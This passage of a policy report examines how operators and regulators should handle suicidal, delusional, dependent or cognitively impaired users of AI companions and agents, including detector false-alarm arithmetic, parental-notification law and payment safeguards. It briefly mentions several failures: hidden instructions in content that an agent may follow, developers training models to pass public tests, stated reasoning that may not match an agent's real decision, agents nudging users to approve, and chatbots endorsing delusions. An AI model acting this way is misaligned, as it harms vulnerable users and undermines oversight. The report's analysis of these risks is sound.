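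*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The models wrote the next reply at each point in a history, and another model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or failing to discourage self-harm. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-promoting behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the replies checked for this.

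Longer histories made some behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm in response to suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A safety test that starts each conversation afresh would miss this increase. The researchers deliberately chose harmful episodes, and each model had to continue a conversation that an older chatbot had already led astray, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The AI judge's accuracy against human labels was 77.9%.

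Knowing a user's diagnosis would not solve the problem. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that a disproportionate number of reported cases of AI-related psychosis are first episodes. Like the 40-year-old man who is becoming manic, people having a first episode have no diagnosis to disclose.

Eating disorders are harder to spot because the dangerous requests can look ordinary. Most people who ask for a low-calorie meal plan can use one safely, but it could do serious harm to someone with anorexia. Working with clinical experts, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) found in *Food Noise & False Safety* that certain wording made unsafe replies more likely, and that models often adapted to risky requests without questioning them. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) found that larger models were not reliably safer in such conversations. After comparing an AI judge with one clinician,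 it also warned that AI judges may overestimate how safe replies are. The comparison is a reason to check automated scores, but one clinician is too few to estimate how large their errors are.

### Refusal, a scripted referral or continued conversation

Suppose a man writes to an AI agent at one in the morning that he doesn't see the point of being here any more. It could refuse to discuss it, show him a prepared message with a crisis number, or keep talking while it tries to connect him to help.

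Refusing to engage with a user who mentions suicidal thoughts prevents the agent from giving bad advice, but it leaves the user alone with those thoughts. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, counts a stock refusal in this situation as a harm in itself. Refusal makes sense only for information that would help the user hurt themselves, and the agent can withhold that information while continuing to talk with them.

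A scripted referral is quick, easy to inspect, and can't endorse his despair. It should be the minimum everywhere. But *EMPATH* also warns about chatbots that repeat the same emergency number after someone has declined to call it. Referrals can also hurt people who can't follow them. In one of the donated chats that Nguyen and colleagues studied, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist, and she replied that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

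If the agent keeps talking with the man, it can find out why he won't call. It might offer a text service if he can't face speaking, help him write to his sister, or ask whether he is safe for the next hour. But the conversation could become a substitute for help, and the model's replies could get worse as it goes on. In one earlier multi-turn study, models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures, but 14% of replies still encouraged the user to keep interacting with the model.

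No published trial seems to have compared how people fared after each of the three approaches. In a survey for Mental Health UK, a charity, 20% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said it had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide. These figures are self-reported and don't establish cause. Professionals also don't fully agree on the ideal reply. When three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, they agreed poorly because some prioritized safety and others prioritized keeping the person engaged or cultural context.

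The best default is probably a short, supportive conversation that includes a referral. The agent should acknowledge what the man said, ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and offer help in more than one form. If he declines, it should change the offer instead of repeating it. Asking directly has a precedent in the United States, where mental health services accredited by the Joint Commission must use a validated tool to screen patients aged 12 or over for suicidal thoughts.

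Before releasing a chatbot, operators can test how it responds to people seeking help. In *EMPATH*, one model plays these people, drawing on 140 starting situations and 34 characters in Mexican Spanish and American English. Unlike a fixed list of test questions, the model replies to what the chatbot says, so testers can see how the chatbot reacts in situations such as when someone turns down a phone number it offered.

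### What a flag can justify

Crises are rare among a chatbot's users, so even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be 15,000 people on a service with 10 million users. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of those people. Its specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly does not flag.

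| Weekly result | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk, flagged | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| People at risk, missed | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | 99,850 | 9,985 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% |
| Full-time staff needed to spend five minutes on each flag | 236 | 49 |

At 99% specificity, about seven in eight of the people flagged are not at risk. They include novelists, nurses, bereaved parents and students writing about *Hamlet*. Raising specificity to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of these false alarms. The table holds sensitivity at 90% to isolate this effect, but in practice a stricter cut-off also misses more people in danger.

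Even a correct flag doesn't mean the person is about to act. Suppose 300 of the 15,000 are in immediate danger and the detector finds 270 of them. Those 270 would be one in 420 of the people flagged at 99% specificity, and one in 87 at 99.9%. An operator therefore couldn't honestly call such a flag proof of an imminent threat.

A second check can remove most of the false flags. If trained reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, then 71% of confirmed cases are correct when the classifier's specificity is 99%, and 96% are correct when it is 99.9%. The easiest second check is to ask the user. Some people will lie or leave, but a clear answer is better evidence than a classifier's score.

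Nguyen and colleagues argue that an operator should need more evidence for a more intrusive response, and should not make a high-stakes response based on automated detection alone. Operators could apply the same principle to crises.

| What the operator has | What it can justify | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| One automated flag, about 12% likely to be correct | Asking directly, a gentler tone, a visible crisis number | Locking the account or contacting anyone |
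| A stricter flag, about 57% likely to be correct | Pausing the task, a one-tap connection to a crisis line, review by trained staff | Telling a parent, partner or employer |
| The user's own confirmation, or a trained reviewer's | Help with staying safe tonight, a live counsellor, an offer to contact someone the user chooses | Overriding the user's choice of contact |
| A stated intention to act soon, which a trained person has checked | Contacting someone without consent, if the user won't accept help and the contact seems safe | Sharing more of the conversation than the emergency requires |

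An operator should continue the protocol after a low-risk assessment, leaving the crisis number and the offer of help in place. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. That doesn't make assessment worthless, since most deaths will occur in the low-risk group if staff rate nearly everyone as low risk.

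These measures all depend on scanning private conversations. At 99% specificity, human review would also expose the conversations of nearly 100,000 people a week who were not at risk. Some people confide in software because they think nobody is listening. In a screening interview that Peart and colleagues describe, people who believed the interviewer was fully automated reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than people who believed a person was involved. If users expect staff to read their conversations, some will probably stop disclosing that they are in danger.

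An operator can reduce this intrusion on privacy by scanning messages as they arrive, showing reviewers only the flagged passage, and keeping the results from its advertising and engagement teams. It should also tell users, before they confide anything, when a person might read their messages. With these safeguards, scanning for explicit signs of suicide risk seems justified, because the agent's first response to a flag can be as mild as a question.

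### Telling a parent or someone else

Under Adam's Law, an operator must act when it determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. According to the text in GovBuddy, it can either notify a parent whose account is linked, if this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child it is doing so, or give the child a direct connection to 988 or another crisis line. The office of Senator Padilla, the bill's author, says the law requires operators to notify a parent in such cases, but the text lets them offer the crisis line instead.

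An earlier, stricter version would have required notifying a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. A threshold that low would have caused many false alarms and given children who knew about the rule a good reason to say less.

The case for telling parents is still strong. A parent can do things a helpline can't, such as sit with a child all night, lock up the medicines or drive to a hospital. Most parents would want to know, and some would never forgive a company that knew and didn't tell them.

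But suppose the 16-year-old who cut her arm did so after her father hit her. If notified, he would learn that she had been confiding in someone. The statute's exception protects her only if the operator knows about the danger, and she may never have mentioned it. The agent should ask her whether it is safe for her father to know, and wait for her answer unless the delay would be dangerous. The law requires notice to the child but doesn't require it to come before notice to the parent.

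The exception also seems not to cover cases where a child has already seriously harmed herself. If an operator knows of the harm from the conversations, it must notify a parent "if practicable", and this clause doesn't mention danger from the parent. The operator must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, and the law preserves parents' existing rights to request a child's data, so the father could obtain a record of what the girl said about him. The legislature should extend the exception to these notifications and data requests, and let operators notify a safer adult or a child protection service.

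For most children, it is better to connect the child directly to a crisis line first, and to notify a parent if the child agrees or won't use the line. California's memory rules allow this because they don't count information needed for a child's safety as persistent memory. New York's memory limit has no such exception.

China gives operators less choice. They must ask users for a guardian or emergency contact at registration, according to City-Yuwa. The December draft had required this only for minors and older people, according to the law firm William Fry. Operators must intervene and promptly get in touch with the guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly shows signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, or has suffered or is facing a major financial loss.

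Alerting the contact a user has named could save the life of an isolated man with one good friend, but it could endanger a woman who named her husband at registration and later tells her AI companion that she is afraid of him. The Measures require operators to protect privacy while identifying risks, but they make no exception to the duty to alert the contact when that person is dangerous. Operators should at least let users change the contact easily, name a second one and mark anyone who must not be told. The duty also depends on users having someone to name, and the people most attached to a companion may not.

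The draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger's sudden appearance in a conversation the user believed was private could make the crisis worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final Measures dropped this requirement. An agent can get most of the benefit of a takeover by asking, "Would you like to talk to a trained person now?", and connecting only those who say yes.

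Operators should review each serious case, including whether the flag was right, whether the user accepted help and whether the contact harmed anyone. They also need to look for cases they missed, for example by following up complaints from families. California's annual reports count referrals, so they won't show any of this.

### Dependence that grows slowly

Dependence rarely requires immediate action, so an operator has time to gather better evidence and start with small changes. But the operator lacks a good way to tell dependence from heavy or affectionate use.

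Nguyen and colleagues looked for 14 behaviours in users' messages, including treating the chatbot as a real companion, leaving emotional judgements to it, claiming that only it could meet their needs, and becoming distressed when it changed. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 chat histories, and at most one in six of those showed visible harm. The most common behaviour, treating the chatbot as a real companion, appeared in 58 of the 72, so it is nearly useless as a warning of harm.

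In tests, software detected 12 of the 14 behaviours fairly well. It never detected the other two, returning compulsively and no longer needing to talk to other people. These are close to what most people mean by dependence, but the data contained only six examples of them. Compulsive return is probably easier to detect from when someone opens the app than from what they write.

The test conditions also made the detectors' task easier. The test included one message with the behaviour for every four without it, and the researchers warn that a smaller share of flags could be correct in real use. Suppose a detector finds 95% of users' claims that only the chatbot can meet their needs, and 95% of its flags in that test are correct. It is then wrongly flagging 1.25% of the other messages. Only 16 of the 12,726 user messages in the full collection contained such a claim. If the detector ran on all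 of them, it would find about 15 of these claims and wrongly flag about 159 other messages, so roughly 9% of its flags would be correct. The real figure might be higher, since half the comparison messages in the test were deliberately difficult.

The study also could show little about dependence that grows slowly, because half of the 63 people whose chats had usable dates had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. To learn which signs come before harm, researchers would have to follow people for months and ask about their sleep, work and friendships as well as read their messages.

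China's draft Measures would have required operators to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, according to William Fry. The final Measures require reminders, including one after every two hours of continuous use. City-Yuwa's translation applies the two-hour reminder to all users, whereas Latham & Watkins's summary applies it only to users who show dependence. If the translation is right, operators can meet the two-hour requirement by timing each user's session, without assessing whether the user is dependent.

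Nguyen and colleagues suggest matching the response to the behaviour. If someone keeps asking the agent to judge his relationships, it can ask what he thinks before offering a view, or give several interpretations. If someone says that nobody else understands her, the agent can encourage other sources of support and stop presenting itself as uniquely available. These changes do very little harm to a wrongly flagged user, so an operator can make them on weak evidence.

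Stronger steps should wait until the pattern has lasted for weeks and the user has had a chance to explain it. With the 78-year-old widow who has stopped going to choir, the agent might first ask whether she misses it. If she says she does and that she has been staying up late to chat, the operator could offer to stop sending notifications and to end their conversations at eleven, then gradually earlier. If she says she left because of her heart and that the agent is the best part of her day, the agent should believe her and leave the settings alone.

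The operator shouldn't tell her family unless she asks it to. Slowly growing dependence in an adult isn't the kind of emergency that would justify breaking her confidence. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a false alarm does real damage if it disrupts a relationship the user finds supportive. They also warn that monitoring could become surveillance if operators keep the signals as lasting profiles or use them to increase engagement. Asking a simple question every few weeks, such as "Have you tried to cut down and found it hard?", would invade her privacy less than continuously analyzing everything she writes, and would be closer to the definition of dependence.

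### When a companion changes or disappears

Suddenly ending access to an AI companion can hurt the same people an operator is trying to protect. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described losing a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Smaller changes can hurt too. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' collection had credited her companion with keeping her alive. She later told it that it had stopped sending her messages, flowers and poems.

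China requires operators to tell users before ending a service, or to publish a notice promptly if advance warning is impossible. The Measures set no minimum period, so a day's warning might be enough. The rule covers only the end of a service, so an update that changes a chatbot's personality, like Replika's in 2023, would apparently need no notice. A separate article does give users the right to copy their chat records.

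A better rule would set a fixed transition period, perhaps 60 days, for closing a service or making a major change to a companion's memory or manner. During that time, the operator would explain the change in a message from the company, let people save their conversations and give extra support to anyone who reacted badly. It could also reduce features in stages. The companion should not plead with users to follow it to another product.

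If an update makes an AI companion encourage self-harm, the operator has to withdraw it at once. China's Measures require operators to restrict or suspend a service that poses a major safety risk. The operator can still keep a basic, safe version of the companion running, so that someone who opens the app at three in the morning gets a reply and a way to reach a person.

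## Set limits on agents that spend, sign and decide for people

A man can ignore bad advice from a chatbot. But if he has given an AI agent delegated authority, meaning the power to buy, pay or sign for him, the agent may act on a bad decision before he, his bank or his daughter has a chance to notice the mistake.

### What changes when an agent acts

Buying something usually involves a series of small decisions, and an agent can run them together. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, calls this "bundling". An agent asked to switch someone's provider might gather personal data, compare products, accept a contract, start a payment and pass data to other companies almost at once. A single "yes, switch me" then has to serve as consent to the contract, the payment and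 the data transfer, and few people would have all three in mind when they said it.

Errors also do more harm when an agent can act on them. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that a new car insurer has accepted her, she may catch the mistake when she reads the paperwork. But if an agent makes the same mistake and cancels her old policy, she is driving uninsured, even though nobody tried to mislead her.

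People differ in how closely they would watch such an agent. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report to the board of the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), commissioned a survey of 5,026 adults. Some 36% would probably or definitely use AI that only made financial recommendations, and 20% would use AI that acted by itself within goals they had set. The survey also found that 7% of adults had little confidence in their own ability to use AI but tended to trust what it told them. If an agent asks these people for permission, they may approve every request.

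### Whose agent it is

A buyer's agent should look for the best deal, while a seller's agent is there to make the sale, but the two can look identical on a phone. The DRCF describes a retailer's assistant that recommends products, applies discounts and arranges refunds. It searches only that retailer's catalogue, but its helpful manner encourages customers to mistake it for an independent adviser.

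Many agents fall in between. A man may download an agent to do his shopping, but its operator may earn commission from the shops. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA worries that such an agent may not be a "faithful servant". Mills expects a bank's own app to have stronger incentives to steer people towards the bank's products, whereas a platform might influence them through rankings and defaults. The DRCF warns that sellers could compete to be favoured by the assistant instead of offering the best product or price.

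Mills suggests that an agent people set up for themselves might protect them better, by filtering out manipulative prompts and comparing the whole market consistently. That seems right, but the people who most need protection are probably the least likely to set one up.

### Experiments on buying and selling

Researchers have tested AI buyers mostly in simulated shops. Allouah, Besbes, Figueroa and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. Position strongly affected what the agents bought, although the most favourable position varied by model. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose ones the shop endorsed. When a seller's AI made small changes to a product description to suit these preferences, the product could gain a substantial share of sales.

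In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents favored the first offer so strongly that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that a better offer did. People usually hand a search to an agent so that it will keep looking, even if they might take the first offer themselves when in a hurry.

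An agent's quality can matter as much as its loyalty. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun, Nian and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over consumer goods. Some models got their users much better deals than others, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. Mills found that only 11% of AI users pay for a tool for personal use or study. If sellers can afford stronger models than their customers can, poorer customers may lose money without seeing the negotiations.

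A seller's chatbot can also influence human buyers directly. In a behavioural experiment, Werner, Soraperra, Calvano and colleagues (2024) found that conversational AI could shift people's product preferences without their noticing.

All four studies used older models, and today's agents probably make fewer simple mistakes. But better models won't remove a conflict of interest, and a more capable agent could be more skilful at earning its operator a commission. The studies show how steering can happen, but none focused on people with dementia, debts or low literacy, so they don't show who loses most from it.

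### What vulnerable people could gain

An agent would get customers the better deals that the CMA hopes for by watching prices all year, flagging unused subscriptions and acting before a cheap tariff runs out. Mills makes the stronger argument that good results would no longer depend on customers' financial skill and constant attention. Only 9% of people in the UK take regulated financial advice, and savers keep about £300 billion in low-interest accounts. For someone with depression who can't face opening letters, an agent that pays the electricity bill on time may do more good than any disclosure.

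Many of them may never get this help. In the Mills survey, the 24% who said nothing would encourage them to use AI for their finances were generally older and on lower incomes. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) reports that vulnerable customers use digital banking about as much as others do, but are more than three times as likely to leave a task unfinished because a digital or AI tool didn't work for them. With an agent, an unfinished task could leave a customer with a cancelled policy and no replacement.

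Debt advisers told the Mills team about clients who had first asked a general-purpose AI service and received wrong information. The advisers then had to change the clients' minds, which is hard because a false belief can keep influencing people after someone has corrected it. An agent with access to the clients' money might have acted on the wrong information before they spoke to an adviser.

### The rules that already apply

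Under UK consumer law, a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) explains this responsibility and advises businesses to train agents to respect customers' rights, have people check the agents' work, and fix problems quickly, especially when they affect vulnerable customers.

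The CMA expects the operator of a deal-finding agent to disclose clearly how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and what links the operator has with suppliers. Steering customers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. But the guidance doesn't forbid commission, so an operator may comply even if a payment influences the ranking, provided it discloses the payment and doesn't mislead anyone. Disclosure does little for a man who no longer reads what his agent shows him. In the EU, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might cover an agent that targeted his disability or his debts.

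Financial firms have heavier duties. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for customers and to avoid causing foreseeable harm. Under the FCA's 2021 guidance, customers can be vulnerable because of poor health, a life event such as bereavement, little capacity to absorb a financial shock, or low financial or digital skills. The DRCF says firms using agents may need ways to detect vulnerable customers and treat them appropriately. Detecting them means looking for signs of vulnerability in how people spend and what they write.

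The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November 2026, sets out what the regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that its main concern is agents that go beyond providing information and start moving money, arranging loans or making investments at speed. Their operators must work out which of these activities need FCA authorisation. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator then described good and poor practice and called for clear limits on agents.

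A general assistant that only discusses mortgages may fall outside FCA regulation. About 26% of adults in the Mills survey trust such tools for financial advice, but only around two in five people correctly identified the protection they would have. People who follow bad advice from an authorised adviser can normally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but they may not be able to if the advice came from an unregulated chatbot.

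Payment law is the least prepared because it generally assumes that a person approves each payment. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the UK's authentication rules badly suited to an agent making many payments for someone. HM Treasury asked in its July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The FCA is planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

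Fraud shows why liability matters. The DRCF explains that criminals can hide instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary by Arzu Abbasova, asks who should bear the loss when an agent pays a fraudster. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. But those rules were designed for cases where the fraudster deceives a person rather than the software acting for them.

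The answer will also affect how convenient agents are. Mills expects that if a bank can't pass on losses caused by another company's agent, it will require users to confirm every step with the bank itself. A user who told his agent not to interrupt him could then still get requests from the bank all day.

China has addressed delegated authority more directly. Three agencies issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, according to gov.cn. The guidelines, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The guidelines also warn of addiction and emotional dependence among minors and older people.

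The three categories are sensible, but the guidelines don't specify which purchases belong in each. A final say also does little good after an instant transfer to a stranger, so such transfers need either a delay beforehand or a way to get the money back.

### Loyalty, interfaces and help with deciding

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes a **duty of loyalty** under which companies that people trust with their data must not use it, or design their products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. This duty would stop the operator of an AI agent from ranking loans by commission, even if it disclosed the commission. It is narrower than a general duty of care, which also covers harm that doesn't involve a conflict of interest.

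English law doesn't impose a duty of loyalty on every intermediary. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged loans for their customers, and took commission from the lenders, owed those customers no such duty, because the dealers were pursuing their own interest in selling cars. An operator that profits from sales could argue the same about its agent. The court did find one loan unfair, partly because the commission was very large and the customer had not been properly told about it.

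*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) raises the deeper objection that a company can't be loyal to its users if its business depends on exploiting them and its directors also owe duties to shareholders. This objection is strong against a vague promise of loyalty from a company funded by advertising, but much weaker against a specific rule that a buyer's agent may not take money from sellers, because operators could charge users instead. Poorer users might then lose a free service.

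**Rules for user interfaces** would govern what users can see and control. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and found six features that regulators could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over
- a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on sensitive sites
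- rules the user can set, such as when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory the user can inspect and edit
- a display showing whether the agent is confined to a restricted part of the computer, and whether that restriction is working

Inspectors can check such features without judging anyone's best interests. But Feng and colleagues point out that an agent's stated reasoning may not match what drove its decision, that people in watch mode may stop paying attention, and that an agent might nudge its user towards approval. They recommend testing the effects on users, and starting with features that companies have little commercial reason to offer. To protect vulnerable people, the tests should include users who tire easily or struggle to remember what they have just read.

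**Supported decision-making** means helping someone with impaired capacity to understand, weigh and communicate a choice, while leaving the choice to them. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for this kind of support. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can decide for themselves. Others must take all practicable steps to help someone decide before treating them as unable to, and an unwise decision isn't proof of incapacity.

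An agent could support a man well by reading a contract aloud, explaining it in short sentences and reminding him that he bought the same kettle on Tuesday. But it can also hide the signs that he needs help. A shop assistant may notice that he is confused, while a seller dealing with his agent sees only an ordinary order. This matters because a contract usually binds someone who lacked capacity unless the other side knew or should have known.

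These proposals deal with different failures.

| Problem | Duty of loyalty | Interface rules | Supported decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent favours a lender that pays commission | Forbids it | Show the commission, if he reads it | A helper may spot it |
| The agent cancels the wrong policy | Little help, since no interests conflict | Let him stop it, if he acts in time | A helper can check important changes first |
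| He forgets an order and places it again | Little help | Show recent orders | The agent reminds him, and he decides |
| His helper takes money | No protection | Record who changed the settings | Adds to the risk unless someone checks the helper |

A ban on seller payments to buyers' agents should probably cover everyone, so that no one has to prove a disability to be protected. Interface rules and support, however, have to fit the person. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests delegating routine, low-risk, reversible tasks almost completely, with more explanation, consent or human help for important ones. It also warns about guessing motives. An older person who misses a dose of medicine may have forgotten it, be confused or have refused it deliberately. The reason for an unusual payment is just as unclear.

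### Forty payments a month

Suppose a man of 76 with mild cognitive decline lives alone and wants to keep doing so. He understands his finances when he has time to think, but he forgets bills and sometimes orders things twice. His agent makes 40 payments in a typical month: 32 of £30 or less, six above £30 and up to £150, and two above £150. He can choose which payments it must ask him about.

| The agent asks about | Interruptions a month | Most that could leave his account unseen |
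|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 40 | £0 |
| Payments over £30 | 8 | £960 |
| Payments over £150 | 2 | £1,860 |

The £960 is 32 payments of £30, and the £1,860 adds six payments of £150. The DRCF warns that too many requests can cause "consent fatigue", in which people stop reading them and approve them automatically. Suppose he would catch 80% of wrong payments if the agent asked him eight times a month, but only 30% if it asked 40 times. Asking about every payment would then give him a 30% chance of catching a wrong £20 payment, but lower his chance of catching a wrong £500 one from 80% to 30%. The £30 threshold is better for him because a £500 mistake would hurt far more.

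Each setting affects his independence and privacy differently. Forty requests make him feel that he needs permission to buy a newspaper, though nobody else learns what he buys. With a £150 threshold, the agent rarely interrupts him, but he has handed it most of his everyday choices. At any threshold, a request on a locked phone screen should not show that he is paying a clinic.

The sums in the table also depend on the agent making its usual number of payments. A faulty agent, or one misled by a fraudster, could make 100 payments of £29 and spend £2,900 without crossing the £30 threshold. A **monthly cap** on unconfirmed spending would limit this loss. If his small payments average £15, they come to £480, so a cap of £600 leaves him £120 to spare and cuts the largest unseen loss from £960 to £600. He would lose some independence in an expensive month such as December, when he may reach the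 cap and have to confirm every further purchase. His bank should enforce the cap, because a faulty agent may miscount. The bank can already see his payments, so he gives up very little privacy.

A **cooling-off period** would hold any payment over £150 to someone he has never paid before, perhaps for 24 hours. If one of his two larger payments each month is his rent, the delay would affect only the other. It would let him reconsider on a better day and interrupt a scam that depends on panic. UK firms may already delay payments they suspect are fraudulent by up to 72 hours, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments*. This delay would apply without any suspicion, so nobody would have to analyse his behaviour and he would lose almost no privacy.

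It does limit his independence when a pipe bursts and the plumber wants £200 today. An exception for emergencies would defeat the purpose, because a fraudster would tell him to say it was an emergency. He could instead approve a plumber, a garage and a locksmith in advance. He can also cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but that right won't help him recover a bank transfer from a thief who has disappeared.

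A **trusted contact** is the most powerful of these safeguards and the most intrusive. If his daughter could see all 40 payments, she would learn about his prescriptions, his betting and his presents to a woman she dislikes. If she could also veto them, he would need her permission to spend his own money. Relatives also sometimes steal, so he may need protection from the contact.

He could limit her role to when it is most useful. The agent would alert her only if he tried to release a delayed payment early or raise his cap. The message would say that he might like a call about a payment, but wouldn't give the amount or the recipient. She could talk to him but couldn't approve or block anything. He would see every message she received, and could name a friend or a professional adviser instead of her.

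The best combination for him is probably the £30 threshold, the £600 cap, the 24-hour delay and these limited alerts. He should choose the settings himself while he is thinking clearly, and practise using them. Stricter settings should take effect at once and looser ones after a few days, so that a caller who has frightened him can't talk him out of every protection in ten minutes. The wait for looser settings briefly restricts his freedom to change his mind, but he will have agreed to it in advance.

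If his memory gets worse, the agent shouldn't quietly take over more of his decisions. An ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it loses capacity, and it is unclear what happens to the authority he gave to software. A lasting power of attorney continues, but English law requires the attorney to be an adult or, for financial matters, a trust corporation, so he can't appoint the agent. He could appoint his daughter while he still has capacity. She could keep the agent to pay his bills, but she would have to act in his best interests and help him make the decisions he could still manage.

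## Check compliance and enforce the rules

An operator can install every safeguard the law requires without making anyone safer. For example, a law might require a chatbot to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. An assessor can read the operator's policy to check that it planned the referral, and run a few hundred test conversations to measure how often the referral appears. To learn whether the referral helps, the assessor has to find out what happened to real users afterwards. Current laws require many documents and some testing, but almost no follow-up of this kind.

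### Assessments, audits and annual reports

California and China both make operators examine their own products. California also requires an outside audit, but at first only of large companies.

| | Adam's Law: risk assessment | Adam's Law: audit | China: safety assessment | SB 243: annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The operator | An outside auditor | The operator | The operator |
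| When | Before a new or substantially changed chatbot goes live, from July 2027 | By January 2029 for existing chatbots, then every two years | Before launch, after major changes, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Every year from July 2027 |
| What it covers | Possible harm to children and how the operator reduces it | Whether the operator has the required policies and follows them | Safety measures, training data, emergencies, users' ages and time spent, complaints | The number of crisis referrals, and the protocols |
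| Who sees the result | The auditor | The attorney general and the public, in summary | The provincial regulator | The public |

Adam's Law, as it appears on GovBuddy, requires an operator to describe how it tested for each kind of harm and to justify any decision to rely only on public tests. This is useful because a developer can train a model to pass a public test. However, the law counts psychological harm only if it is severe and foreseeable in "a reasonable child". A court might take that to mean a reasonable child in the user's circumstances. Until one does, an operator could argue that it need not test its chatbot for harm to depressed children, who may be the most likely to be harmed.

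The auditor's report must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, so the audit covers more than paperwork. But the operator can restrict note-taking and copying to protect its trade secrets. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. Parents get a shorter summary on the operator's website. The final law does not let researchers study anonymised audit data or require the attorney general to publish the industry's common failings every year, though an earlier version would have done both, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

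The statute contains two versions of the audit section, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. If AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January, the version that applies will not require the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury. Auditors would then face that penalty only if another law imposed it.

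China's user thresholds are sensible because rare harms show up only among large numbers of users. If a companion seriously harms one user in 10,000, an operator with 5,000 users will probably have no cases, while an operator with 100,000 will have about ten. According to Latham & Watkins, provincial regulators review the assessments in writing every year and can inspect an operator that hasn't done one. The same Measures ban content that violates "socialist core values", so operators also answer to these regulators for political speech. Another country could copy the thresholds without the speech ban.

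### Why a count of referrals can't show success

SB 243 requires operators to report each year how many times they referred someone to a crisis service and what their protocols are, and the text on LegiScan forbids adding anything else to the report. An earlier version, described in another analysis from the California Legislature, would have required operators to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The state would have learned more about the product from that number.

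Suppose two operators each report 10,000 referrals in a year.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a suicidal user | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Detected and referred | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Referrals after a false alarm | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **Referrals in the annual report** | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| Suicidal users who then contacted a service | 2,700 | 400 |

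An operator that detects nine in ten suicidal conversations can report the same number of referrals to the state as one that detects only one in five. Changes from year to year are just as hard to interpret. A fall in referrals could mean that fewer users were suicidal, that the operator weakened its detector, or that users had learned not to mention suicide because the chatbot kept giving them the same phone number.

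### Outcomes and a comparison group

A better report would include how often the chatbot failed to recognize suicide risk when outside testers posed as suicidal users, and how many real users acted on a referral. A crisis service could count the contacts it receives through a link or phone number unique to each operator, without telling the operator who got in touch.

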